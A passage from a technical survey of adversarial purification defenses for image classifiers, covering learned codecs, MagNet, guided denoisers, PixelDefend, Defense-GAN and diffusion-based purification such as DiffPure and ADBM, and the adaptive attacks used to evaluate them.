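A learned codec replaces JPEG's cosine transform with trained networks. An encoder turns the image into a compact set of rounded numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. At small file sizes, the result usually looks much better than a JPEG, so it might be easier to classify.

Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, compared two learned codecs, HiFiC and ELIC, with JPEG on ImageNette. Under ten steps of iterative FGSM at 8/255, a ResNet-50 without a denoiser classified 4% of images correctly. When the attack did not include the codec, accuracy was 96% with HiFiC and 98% with either ELIC or JPEG. When the attack computed gradients through the codec, accuracy fell to 20% with HiFiC, 28% with ELIC and 21% with JPEG. The learned codecs had a clearer advantage with a vision transformer, but accuracy under the stronger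 attack was still only 8% with HiFiC and 20% with ELIC, compared with 4% for JPEG.

Compressing an image many times can make the attacker's gradient useless without making the system much more robust. After five rounds of JPEG, accuracy exceeded 90% at 8/255, even though the attacker had differentiated through all five. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by members of the same team, explained this result a few months later. On ImageNet, 50 rounds of JPEG kept 67.9% accuracy under a PGD attack that differentiated through all 50. When the attacker differentiated through only one round, accuracy fell to 7.1%, close to the 5.5% for a single round of JPEG.

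The second paper's main subject is realism, which differs from accuracy of reconstruction. Distortion is the average difference between an image x and its reconstruction x̂:

D = E[Δ(x, x̂)]

Here Δ could be the ℓ2 distance. Realism doesn't compare individual images. It measures how closely the distribution of all reconstructions matches that of natural images:

R = −d(p_X̂, p_X)

where d is a measure of the difference between two distributions, so the highest possible realism is zero. Suppose a codec has discarded the exact texture of the leaves on a tree. A blur keeps distortion low because it is never far from any possible texture, but no natural tree looks like that. A realistic codec generates sharp leaves, which may all be in the wrong places. Training minimizes file size + λD − βR, and a larger β gives more realism.

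Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstructions hinder attackers because they avoid artifacts that the classifier never saw in training, and because the generated detail can cover up what remains of the perturbation.

To test this, they used two codecs with an adjustable realism setting, MRIC and CRDR. They also compared HiFiC with Hyperprior, a related codec not trained for realism. They used PGD with gradients through the real codec and also designed four adaptive attacks. One treats the codec as the identity in the backward pass. Another takes gradients from a U-Net, an image-to-image network, trained to imitate the codec. A third doesn't use the classifier and instead maximizes the difference between the reconstruction and the input. The last, for codecs with adjustable realism, takes gradients from the same codec at whichever realism setting gives the strongest attack. The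 codecs are all deterministic, so the attacks don't need EOT.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under the attack the team selected as most effective for each codec. They ran only the PGD-based attacks on MRIC.

| Codec | Realism | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC | High | 63.1% | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |
| MRIC | Low | 52.8% | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
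| CRDR | High | 61.7% | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| CRDR | Low | 46.0% | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| HiFiC | High | 61.5% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| Hyperprior | Low | 78.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ELIC | Low | 60.0% | 16.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| JPEG | Low | 70.3% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

High realism helped in every pair. It also helped with a vision transformer, where CRDR kept about 28% accuracy at 4/255 with high realism and 14% with low. But HiFiC did worse than ELIC at 4/255 despite being more realistic, so realism can't be the only factor.

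### Realism or gradient masking

A white-box attack can make a defense look much more robust than it is, as happened with Hyperprior. Under PGD through the real codec, accuracy at 4/255 was 78.8%, the same as without an attack. It fell to 1.0% when PGD used gradients from the U-Net imitation instead. Räber and colleagues also replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, and a 400-step attack worked about as well as with the real gradient, so the real gradient carried almost no information.

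They argue that realism doesn't protect in this way. For CRDR, the true gradients worked far better than the U-Net's at 4/255. They also measured how much the loss fluctuates around attacked images, and found a standard deviation of 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with low-realism CRDR and 0.32 with high-realism CRDR. Realism therefore didn't make the loss rougher, though both versions of CRDR made it about six times as rough as it was with the classifier alone.

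The number of attack steps matters more. The figures in the table for MRIC and for CRDR at 4/255 come from attacks of only ten steps. Longer PGD attacks on 5,000 images at 4/255 gave much lower accuracies for CRDR:

| PGD steps | High realism | Low realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| 50 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 8.2% |
| 200 | 19.9% | 7.7% |
| 400 | 19.2% | 7.7% |

High realism still gave higher accuracy than low realism under the longer attack, but it lost nearly half of the accuracy it had kept after ten steps. At 8/255, accuracy after 400 steps was 6.5% with high realism and 1.5% with low realism. MRIC's 39.0%, the best result in the main table, would probably fall in the same way under 400 steps.

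Different step counts also explain an apparent sign of masking. At 16/255, the U-Net attack reduced accuracy with high-realism CRDR to 8.0%, while PGD through the real codec reduced it to 13.9%. Räber and colleagues suggest that the true gradients work less well on such heavily altered images, but the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and PGD for only ten. With 100 steps, PGD reduced accuracy to 2.5%.

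Another of their results does suggest that realism slightly masks the gradients. At 8/255, CRDR at its most realistic setting kept 24.3% accuracy against attacks using its own gradients, but 21.2% against attacks using gradients from a less realistic setting. Attacks on the low-realism version worked best with that version's own gradients. The 400-step attacks used each codec's own gradients, so 19.2% may still be too high.

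Even if masking explains little of the gap, the cause may simply be that ResNet-50 classifies realistic pictures better. High-realism CRDR has a clean accuracy of 61.7%, compared with 46.0% for the low-realism version. After 400 attack steps at 4/255, they keep about 31% and 17% of their clean accuracy, respectively, so the difference in clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole gap. But the classifier probably also gets many blurred reconstructions right only narrowly, which makes them easier to attack. Training it on low-realism reconstructions, as Guo and colleagues did with their denoisers, would show how much of the gap remains. This explanation is compatible with the first one Räber and colleagues give, that realistic images stay close to the classifier's training data, but it would mean that the benefit of realism depends more on the classifier and less on the defense itself.

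The comparison between HiFiC and Hyperprior is less informative than those within MRIC and CRDR, because the two codecs probably differ in more than realism. Hyperprior barely lowered clean accuracy, and even an unaware attack at 4/255 reduced accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 59.5% for HiFiC, so Hyperprior probably removes much less of the image.

Successful attacks on CRDR also had to take a different form, following the edges of objects instead of covering the image evenly. When realism was high, they could change the generated texture while the picture still looked natural. This resembles Liu and Wei's finding that diffusion purifiers largely preserve perturbations that look like natural variation.

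Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of classifiers that were already robust, the 11 best ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard, and every one became less accurate, with and without an attack. At 4/255, the losses ranged from 3.9 to 6.0 percentage points. Without CRDR, even the weakest of these models kept 58.0% accuracy, about three times what an ordinary classifier with CRDR achieved after 400 steps. The team suggests that the codec may discard features that robust models rely on, or that the models may have adapted so closely to clean images and PGD noise that any other change hurts them.

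The study excludes diffusion-based codecs, which are the most realistic, because attacking them at scale would have taken too much computation. CRDR took 1.5 seconds to process 100 images on a single graphics card, while one diffusion purifier took over an hour.

A learned codec also gives attackers a new target. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) describes white-box attacks that make codecs malfunction and perturbations that transfer to codecs the attacker has never seen. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) considers attackers who aim to increase the file size, distort the reconstruction or mislead a later system such as a classifier. It criticizes an earlier codec defense because the attack used to test it did not take the defense into account.

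However, distorting the reconstruction is not enough to defeat the classifier. When Räber and colleagues attacked only the reconstruction at 4/255, accuracy with high-realism CRDR fell from 61.7% to 55.7%, a much smaller drop than when the attack also used the classifier's gradients.

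## Trained denoisers and generative models before diffusion

Learned codecs clean images as a side effect of compression, but between 2017 and 2021 researchers also trained networks specifically to clean attacked images. Adaptive attacks defeated the four best-known designs, three of them within a year, and diffusion models have since replaced them. The two generative designs, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, already used the main idea of diffusion purification, which is to replace a suspicious image with a similar one that is plausible under a model of natural images.

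### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used autoencoders trained only on clean images. Training minimizes the average reconstruction error over N clean images:

(1/N) · Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − ae(xᵢ)‖₂²

A network trained only to reconstruct natural images should reconstruct unnatural ones badly, so MagNet rejects any input whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. A second stage, the reformer, passes the remaining inputs through an autoencoder before they reach the classifier. The detector handles large perturbations, and the reformer handles those too small to cause a noticeable error. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen added detectors that compare the classifier's outputs before and after the autoencoder, much as feature squeezing does. They set each detector's threshold to reject at most 0.1% of clean images on MNIST and 0.5% or 1% on CIFAR-10.

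In MagNet's main tests, the attacks targeted only the classifier. The ℓ2 version of C&W reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, but with MagNet accuracy under this attack was 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Because these figures count a rejected adversarial example as correct but a rejected clean image as an error, accuracy on CIFAR-10 could be higher under attack than on clean images, and it reached 100% under FGSM with a budget of 0.05. Even attacks that did not take MagNet into account could do better with a different distance measure. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) notes that MagNet is less effective against EAD, the C&W variant that concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels.

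Meng and Chen did not claim white-box security. When they ran C&W through the reformer, every adversarial example succeeded. They proposed to keep the attacker guessing instead, by training eight autoencoders and picking one at random for each input. To make the eight differ, they subtracted a diversity term from the training loss:

Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α · Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), a̅e̅(x))

Here MSE is the mean squared error and a̅e̅(x) is the average of the eight outputs. An attack computed on one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about 0% when that autoencoder was used, but accuracy stayed above 90% with each of the others. When one of the eight was chosen at random, accuracy was about 81%, roughly seven-eighths of 93%.

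In this test, the attacker aimed at only one autoencoder at a time. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, aimed at many. They kept to Meng and Chen's rule that the attacker knows the design of the defense but not its parameters, so they trained 32 autoencoders of their own. They then searched for one image x′ that would get past all of them:

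minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

The second term is small when the classifier gives the attacker's label to the output of every reformer Rⱼ. The third is zero when every detector score Dⱼ stays below its threshold τⱼ. Carlini and Wagner made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, to leave a safety margin.

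The resulting images also fooled autoencoders that the attackers had never seen. With randomly chosen target labels, the attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average ℓ2 change rose from 1.64 without the defense to 2.25 with it on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, which is below the usual budget of 0.5. Choosing among autoencoders at random adds little protection if the same perturbation works on nearly all of them.

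Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar defense whose cleaning network learns from FGSM examples. They ran the ordinary C&W attack through the cleaning network, and it always succeeded. The adversarial examples were on average 4.3 away from the original images, and the "cleaned" versions were 5.8 away, so the network made the perturbation larger.

### The guided denoiser

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that small pixel errors in a denoised image do not guarantee that a classifier will label it correctly. They first trained two denoisers on pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet photographs to minimize the pixel difference ‖x − x̂‖₁ between the clean image x and the denoised image x̂. One was an autoencoder, and the other was a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail past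 the narrow middle of the network. The U-Net predicted the perturbation instead of the whole image.

Under attack at 16/255, the U-Net reduced the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016, yet accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error, 0.036, but raised accuracy to 36.7%. To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how far the denoised image remained from the clean one at each layer l of the classifier:

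‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

On 30 images, the error left after denoising with the U-Net was small at the input but grew through the classifier's layers. At the top layer it was nearly as large as the error the attack caused without denoising, and much larger than the error random noise caused. This fits Niu and colleagues' later finding that removing most of a perturbation restores few labels.

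Liao and colleagues then trained the same U-Net to match the classifier's internal values instead of the pixels:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

"Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser" (2018) describes a denoiser trained so that a classifier's activations on the denoised image match its activations on the clean original. The activations were compared at either the last convolutional layer or the logits, which are the raw class scores. The classifier, Inception-v3, stayed fixed during training. The training set contained 210,000 adversarial examples made from 30,000 photographs with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and iterative FGSM, at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. At test time, the denoiser processes each image once.

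The table shows accuracy on 10,000 other photographs. The attacks in the middle columns used the protected classifier, alone or with other networks, and those in the last column used a different classifier.

| Defense | Clean | Protected classifier, 4/255 | Protected classifier, 16/255 | Other network, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
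| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| U-Net, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Adversarial training, no denoiser | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

The denoiser also worked on 250 classes that Liao and colleagues had left out of its training, and it protected a ResNet almost as well as a denoiser trained for that network did. A version with the feature loss beat 106 other teams to win a defense competition at the 2017 NIPS conference.

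The guided denoiser's outputs were farther from the original images, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images were. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removes some of the adversarial perturbation and adds a perturbation of its own that makes the image easier to classify. It learned this correction from attacks on ordinary classifiers, so its training didn't cover attacks on the denoiser itself.

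The tests didn't include such an attack either. Liao and colleagues called some of their attacks "white-box", but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" was the correct term. The denoiser is differentiable and deterministic, so an adaptive attacker needs neither BPDA nor EOT. Athalye and Carlini ran plain PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, in the same 2018 note in which they broke pixel deflection. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded.

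They added that *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) had also found the denoiser ineffective. That paper promotes SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the loss alone. SPSA adds a random pattern of +δ and −δ to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another, and compares the two losses. An attacker can average over many patterns to find a useful direction even when a defense has no usable gradient.

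### PixelDefend

The guided denoiser needs adversarial examples for training. PixelDefend needs only clean images, from which it learns how probable any given picture is. Song and colleagues used PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, which predicts each value in an image from the values before it. The probability of the image is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The order runs left to right along each row, starting at the top. For every color value, the model outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible levels.

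The defense should return the most probable image x* in which no value differs from the input by more than a set distance, ε_defend. Finding that image exactly is intractable. A standard gradient-based optimizer did not help, and from most starting points it made the image less probable. PixelDefend therefore uses a greedy search, which settles one value at a time:

1. Start with x* equal to the input, and go through its rows, columns and color channels in order.
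2. For the current value v, allow the levels from max(v − ε_defend, 0) to min(v + ε_defend, 255).
3. Compute the model's probability for each level, given the values already cleaned.
4. Replace v with the most probable allowed level and move on.

With ε_defend = 16, for example, a value of 128 can become anything from 112 to 144. If the model assigns the highest probability in this range to 119, the output is 119, and the model uses it to predict the next value. The search never revises earlier values, so it may miss a more probable image that requires a less probable value early on.

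If ε_defend is too small, much of the perturbation remains, and if it is too large, every input turns into the same highly probable picture. Song and colleagues chose an ε_defend of 16 for CIFAR-10. They also tried an adaptive version that leaves an image unchanged if its probability is high enough, but they used knowledge of the attacks to set the cutoff.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the strongest attack tested on a ResNet reduced accuracy to 0% without PixelDefend and 46% with it. PixelDefend also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. When it was added to a network trained on FGSM examples, accuracy under the strongest attack was 69%, or 70% with the adaptive version.

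Song and colleagues also tried an end-to-end attack. They unrolled the pixel-by-pixel search into one very deep network and differentiated through it, but the gradients vanished and the attack left the images unchanged. It also took about ten hours to process 100 images. They took these results as evidence that adversarial examples for the whole system are hard to find, and published their code for others to attack.

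The failure was a case of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through PixelDefend's search, and so reduced accuracy to the 9% mentioned earlier. PixelDefend's output always stays close to its input by design, so the identity function is probably a good approximation of it when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues also put PixelDefend in front of a network trained on PGD examples, as Mądry and colleagues recommend, and found that the combination was no more robust than the network alone.

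### Defense-GAN

PixelDefend makes limited changes to the input. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, discarded the input and gave the classifier a generated image that resembles it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image. The critic D learns to give natural images higher scores than generated ones, while G learns to raise the scores of its own images:

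min over G, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

To clean an image x, the defense searches for the code whose image is closest to it:

z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

The defense uses gradient descent to find a code z* whose generated image G(z*) is close to the input, then classifies G(z*). Because gradient descent on z easily gets stuck in a poor solution, the defense starts from 10 random codes, takes 200 steps from each, and keeps the closest result. The generator has only learned to produce clean images, so it should be unable to reproduce the perturbation.

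On MNIST, a white-box FGSM attack with a budget of 0.3 reduced one classifier's accuracy to 21.7% without the defense and 98.8% with it. Under the C&W attack, the figures were 14.1% and 98.9%. For these tests, Samangouei and colleagues differentiated through all 200 steps of the search and gave the attacker the random starting codes.

However, as with thermometer encoding, their results suggest that the white-box gradient was misleading. FGSM examples computed on substitute networks, without access to the classifier or the defense, reduced the same system's accuracy to 93.1% and 91.4%. Shortening the search from 200 steps to 25 reduced accuracy under white-box FGSM from 98.8% to 94.7%. Samangouei and colleagues concluded that a longer search makes the defense more robust, but it also makes the gradient harder to use. Against transferred examples, which don't depend on that gradient, accuracy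 eventually fell as the search grew longer because the generator began to reproduce parts of the perturbation.

One weakness of Defense-GAN, which better optimization doesn't remove, is that the generator can't reproduce every clean image. If its closest match to a handwritten 4 looks more like a 9, the classifier gets the clean image wrong. Samangouei and colleagues argue that ideal training would eliminate this error, but acknowledge that GANs are hard to train and that a poorly trained one lowers accuracy with and without an attack. The problem should get worse as images become more varied. Nobody had shown the defense to work on CIFAR-10, so Athalye and colleagues tested it on MNIST.

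The second weakness is that some of the generator's own images are adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found them by searching over codes:

minimize ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original digit, and the second is small when the classifier misclassifies that image. The gradient never passes through the defense's search loop, so it doesn't vanish. The attack found an adversarial example for every digit, and the average change was 1.46 times as large as for the undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would then misclassify it. A more capable generator would reproduce clean images better, but it could probably also produce more of these adversarial examples.

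The real defense's imperfect search protected it at first, because the search often ended at a slightly different code whose image was no longer adversarial. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55% with a maximum ℓ2 change of 0.0051 per pixel, or an ℓ2 distance of about 4 over the 784 pixels of a digit.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, closed this gap in a 2019 revision of their paper. Since the defense may return a slightly different image, they looked for generated images whose neighbors also fool the classifier:

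maximize over z: E[M(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂)], subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

M is the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class beats the correct one, τ is random noise, and σ sets the size of the noise. This is EOT applied to the errors of the defense's search. With the 20,000-step search that Athalye and colleagues had used, accuracy fell to 3%. With the original 200 steps, the defense's output varied more between runs, so Jalal and colleagues tried six values of σ for each image and reduced accuracy to 5%.

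They then used the generator to train a classifier instead of cleaning its inputs. The method searches for pairs of codes that produce similar images but different labels, and trains the classifier to treat both images in a pair alike. Combining this with ordinary adversarial training on MNIST raised accuracy under PGD from 89.9% to 96.3% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

### Langevin steps and the move to diffusion

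PixelDefend searches for the most probable image near the input, and Defense-GAN searches for the image closest to the input that its generator can make. Another approach moves the whole image toward higher probability in small steps, adding random noise at each one. Song and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that denoising autoencoders and estimates of the density gradient move data in this way, and suggested adapting such methods for purification.

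Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2021) did so with an energy-based model in *Stochastic Security*. The model is a network U that assigns each image a number, its energy, which is lower for more probable images, so that p(x) is proportional to exp(−U(x)). Purification repeats the Langevin update:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η · ∇U(xₜ) + √(2η) · zₜ

The gradient term moves the image toward lower energy, and zₜ is fresh Gaussian noise that keeps the image from settling at a nearby energy minimum. The image keeps moving among probable pictures and gradually loses all trace of its starting point, including the perturbation. A run that is too long also erases the original class, so the defense depends on the perturbation disappearing before the class does.

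How fast the adversarial perturbation disappears depends on its direction. Suppose the data are Gaussian and two runs use the same noise, one starting from a clean image and the other from its attacked version. As in Liu and Wei's analysis, each step multiplies the difference between them by 1 − η/σ², where η is the step size and σ² is the variance of the data along that direction. With η = 0.08, ten steps reduce the difference to 43% of its original size along directions with variance 1, and to about a ten-millionth along directions with variance 0.1.

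Hill and colleagues averaged the classifier's output over many random Langevin runs and tested the defense with BPDA and EOT. They reported that the defense made ordinary classifiers about as robust as adversarial training did. However, a long Langevin run can change an image substantially, so an attack with more accurate gradients than BPDA's might be stronger.

Long runs also take a lot of computation. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, reduced them to a few steps with a different training method, denoising score matching. The score is the gradient of log p(x), which equals −∇U(x). A network s learns it from clean images with added Gaussian noise σz:

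minimize E ‖s(x + σz) + z/σ‖₂²

The network's best output is −z/σ on average, which points from the noisy image back toward the clean one. A network trained this way works best on images with that kind of noise, but an adversarial perturbation looks quite different. Yoon and colleagues therefore first add random noise to the input, which partly masks the perturbation, and then remove it by following the score. Diffusion models apply the same training to noise levels ranging from barely visible to pure noise. They generate much more realistic images than the earlier models and became the standard choice for purification from 2022.

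## Diffusion purification step by step

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A purifier adds a moderate amount of noise to the suspicious image, then runs only the later steps of this process to remove that noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) called this method DiffPure. It is still the standard diffusion-based defense for images, according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), and most later purifiers change one part of it.

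### Adding noise

The forward process mixes an image x with noise. Time runs from 0, where the image is intact, to 1, where almost nothing of it remains. At time t*, the noisy image is

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

In this formula, ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn separately for each pixel value. Papers also use ε for the attacker's budget, which is unrelated. The function α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds) falls from 1 toward 0, and β(s) sets how fast noise replaces the image.

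In the usual setup, β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, and pixel values run from −1 to 1. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. At that time step, α is 0.896, so the noisy image is 0.947x + 0.322ε. A pixel with value 120 out of 255 is −0.059 on the −1 to 1 scale. If its noise draw is 0.5, it becomes 0.105, or 141 out of 255. If the draw is −0.5, it becomes 100 out of 255.

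After correcting for the slight shrinking of the image, the noise has a standard deviation of 43 levels, about 5.4 times the largest pixel change that a budget of 8/255 allows. On ImageNet, with t* = 0.15 and a budget of 4/255, the ratio is about 17.

### Removing it again

During training, a network receives a noisy image and the time t, and learns to predict the noise ε by minimizing

E ‖ε − ε_θ(x(t), t)‖²

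where ε_θ is the network's prediction. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = (x(t) − √(1 − α(t)) · ε_θ) / √α(t)

If the network predicts 0.45 for the pixel whose true draw was 0.5, the estimate is 122 instead of 120.

The same network also gives the score at time t, s(x, t) = −ε_θ / √(1 − α(t)), which points toward more probable images.

A single estimate from a very noisy image tends to be blurry because it averages over all the clean images that could lie under the noise. The reverse process therefore works back in small steps of length h:

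x ← x + ½β(t)h · x + β(t)h · s(x, t) + √(β(t)h) · z

The second term undoes the shrinking of the image, and the third moves it toward more probable images. The last term adds a little fresh Gaussian noise z, so the process ends at one plausible image instead of an average of many.

### The DiffPure algorithm

DiffPure needs only a ready-made diffusion model and an ordinary classifier:

1. Choose the noising time t*.
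2. Compute x(t*) from the suspicious image with one draw of noise.
3. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0. With steps of 0.001 and t* = 0.1, this takes 100 steps.
4. Classify the result.

Nie and colleagues used public diffusion models that had not been trained on adversarial examples, but they chose t* to suit the attack, lowering it to 0.075 for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. DiffPure therefore needs no examples of an attack, but the operator still has to guess how large the perturbations will be.

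To remove a perturbation, the network has to include it in the noise it predicts. Suppose an attacker has raised the example pixel from 120 to 128, and the draw is again 0.5. The network returns 120 only if it predicts noise of 0.68 instead of 0.5. The network isn't given the original value, so it can make this correction only if the surrounding pixels make 120 more plausible than 128.

### The argument that noise washes perturbations out

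Nie and colleagues justified DiffPure with a theorem about two distributions, p for clean images and q for attacked ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. If the forward process adds noise to both, then

∂D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) / ∂t ≤ 0

The rate of change is −½β(t) times the average squared difference between the two scores. That average can't be negative, so adding noise keeps bringing the distributions closer together. At some t* they should be close enough that a reverse process trained on noisy clean images also works on noisy attacked ones.

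However, the theorem holds for any two distributions, including pictures of cats and pictures of trucks, so it doesn't show that noise erases the perturbation before the class. *NADD* makes the related point that closeness between distributions doesn't guarantee that an individual image returns to its own class.

A calculation for one CIFAR-10 image also suggests that t* = 0.1 is too early for this explanation to suffice. Each attacked value differs from its clean value by at most 0.18 standard deviations of the noise. If the attacker shifts all 3,072 values by the full budget, the two noisy images are centered 0.18 × √3,072, or about 10, standard deviations apart. Anyone who knew the pattern of the perturbation could tell them apart almost without error. The distance falls to 1 standard deviation only near t* = 0.5. This calculation exaggerates the gap that matters for the theorem, because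 the distributions of clean and attacked images overlap more than two versions of one image do. But Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, also argue that the noisy distributions remain noticeably different at practical noise levels.

If so, the noise hides the change to each pixel but not the overall pattern, and much of the cleaning must happen during denoising, when the network treats patterns that are rare in natural images as noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, which is that the random draws mainly keep an attacker from finding the most damaging direction.

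### Choosing the amount of noise

Adding too little noise leaves the adversarial perturbation in place, while adding too much may cause the model to produce a realistic image of something else. Both effects are easy to calculate for simple data.

Nie and colleagues worked out the reverse process for Gaussian data to check their gradient computation. Their formula implies that, with the noise draws held fixed, purification leaves this share of a perturbation along a direction in which the data have variance σ²:

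σ²α / (1 − α + σ²α)

*NADD* illustrates the opposite danger with data in two clusters, centered at +1 and −1. A noisy point that started in one cluster can end up in the other. The last column of the table gives the probability that this happens under a perfect reverse process if each cluster is a single point. The noise is in levels out of 255.

| t* | Noise | Noise relative to 8/255 | Perturbation left, σ² = 0.1 | Point returns to the wrong cluster |
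|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22 | 2.8 times | 77% | almost never |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5.4 times | 46% | 0.3% |
| 0.15 | 66 | 8.3 times | 27% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 157 | 20 times | 6% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 435 | 54 times | 1% | 46% |

As in Liu and Wei's analysis, how much of a perturbation remains depends on its direction. At t* = 0.1, 8% remains in directions where the data variance σ² is 0.01, and 90% where σ² is 1.

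Real images tolerate more noise than a single number does, because many pixels carry evidence of the class. When Nie and colleagues raised t* from 0.4 to 0.5 on CelebA-HQ, a set of large face photographs, the clean accuracy of a classifier that detects eyeglasses barely changed, from 93.9% to 93.8%. For a classifier that detects smiles, a subtler feature, it fell from 89.8% to 87.6%. On small CIFAR-10 pictures, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 already lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%.

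Nie and colleagues also proved that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. Li and colleagues object that this bound can never be smaller than the perturbation, so it doesn't show that purification brings an image closer to the original. But the bound does give a reason to keep t* no larger than necessary.

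### Changing how the input enters

Several variants are designed to use more noise without losing the content of the image. GDMP, from *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), steers each reverse step toward the input so that the image drifts less. It also repeats the cycle of noising and denoising so that later rounds can remove any perturbation that earlier ones left. But the input contains the perturbation, and according to *NADD*, the guidance can pull the image so close to the input that the model rebuilds the perturbation.

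According to *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and runs the entire reverse process, using the input only to guide each step. The starting point therefore doesn't contain the perturbation, but the guidance can still introduce it. With the same step size, the full process takes ten times as many steps as DiffPure at t* = 0.1.

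COUP omits the forward noising. The COUP paper, *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024), argues that forward noise may change the image's content and that the reverse process already adds enough noise to drown out an adversarial perturbation. COUP also uses the classifier's predictions to guide purification. *NADD* warns that if the attack has already misled the classifier, this guidance can push the image further into the wrong class.

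SSNI, or sample-specific noise injection, follows DiffPure's path but chooses t* separately for each image. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) explains that this choice depends on the size of the diffusion model's score. A large score suggests that an image is far from natural data and needs more noise. Clean images can therefore receive less noise and keep more of their detail. An attacker might look for perturbations that keep the score small.

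Nie and colleagues tried drawing t* at random for each image. A range of 0.085 to 0.115 hardly changed clean accuracy (88.9% instead of 89.0%), while a range of 0.075 to 0.125 lowered it to 88.0%.

### Training on attacked images

A standard diffusion model learns to return from noisy clean images, but a purifier has to return from noisy attacked ones. Li and colleagues' adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) trains for that task directly. For a clean image x with perturbation δ, the training input at time t is

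√α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε + c(t) · δ

c(t) = α(t*)(1 − α(t)) / [√α(t) · (1 − α(t*))]

The coefficient c(t) reduces the perturbation to zero over the reverse process. With t* = 0.1, c(t) is 0.95 at the start, where the input is the noisy attacked image. It falls to 0.26 halfway through, at t = 0.05, and to 0 at the end.

The network's target also changes from the noise alone to the noise plus a multiple of the perturbation. At t* = 0.1 that multiple is 2.94, so for the pixel the attacker raised from 120 to 128, the target is 0.68, the value DiffPure would have needed to predict.

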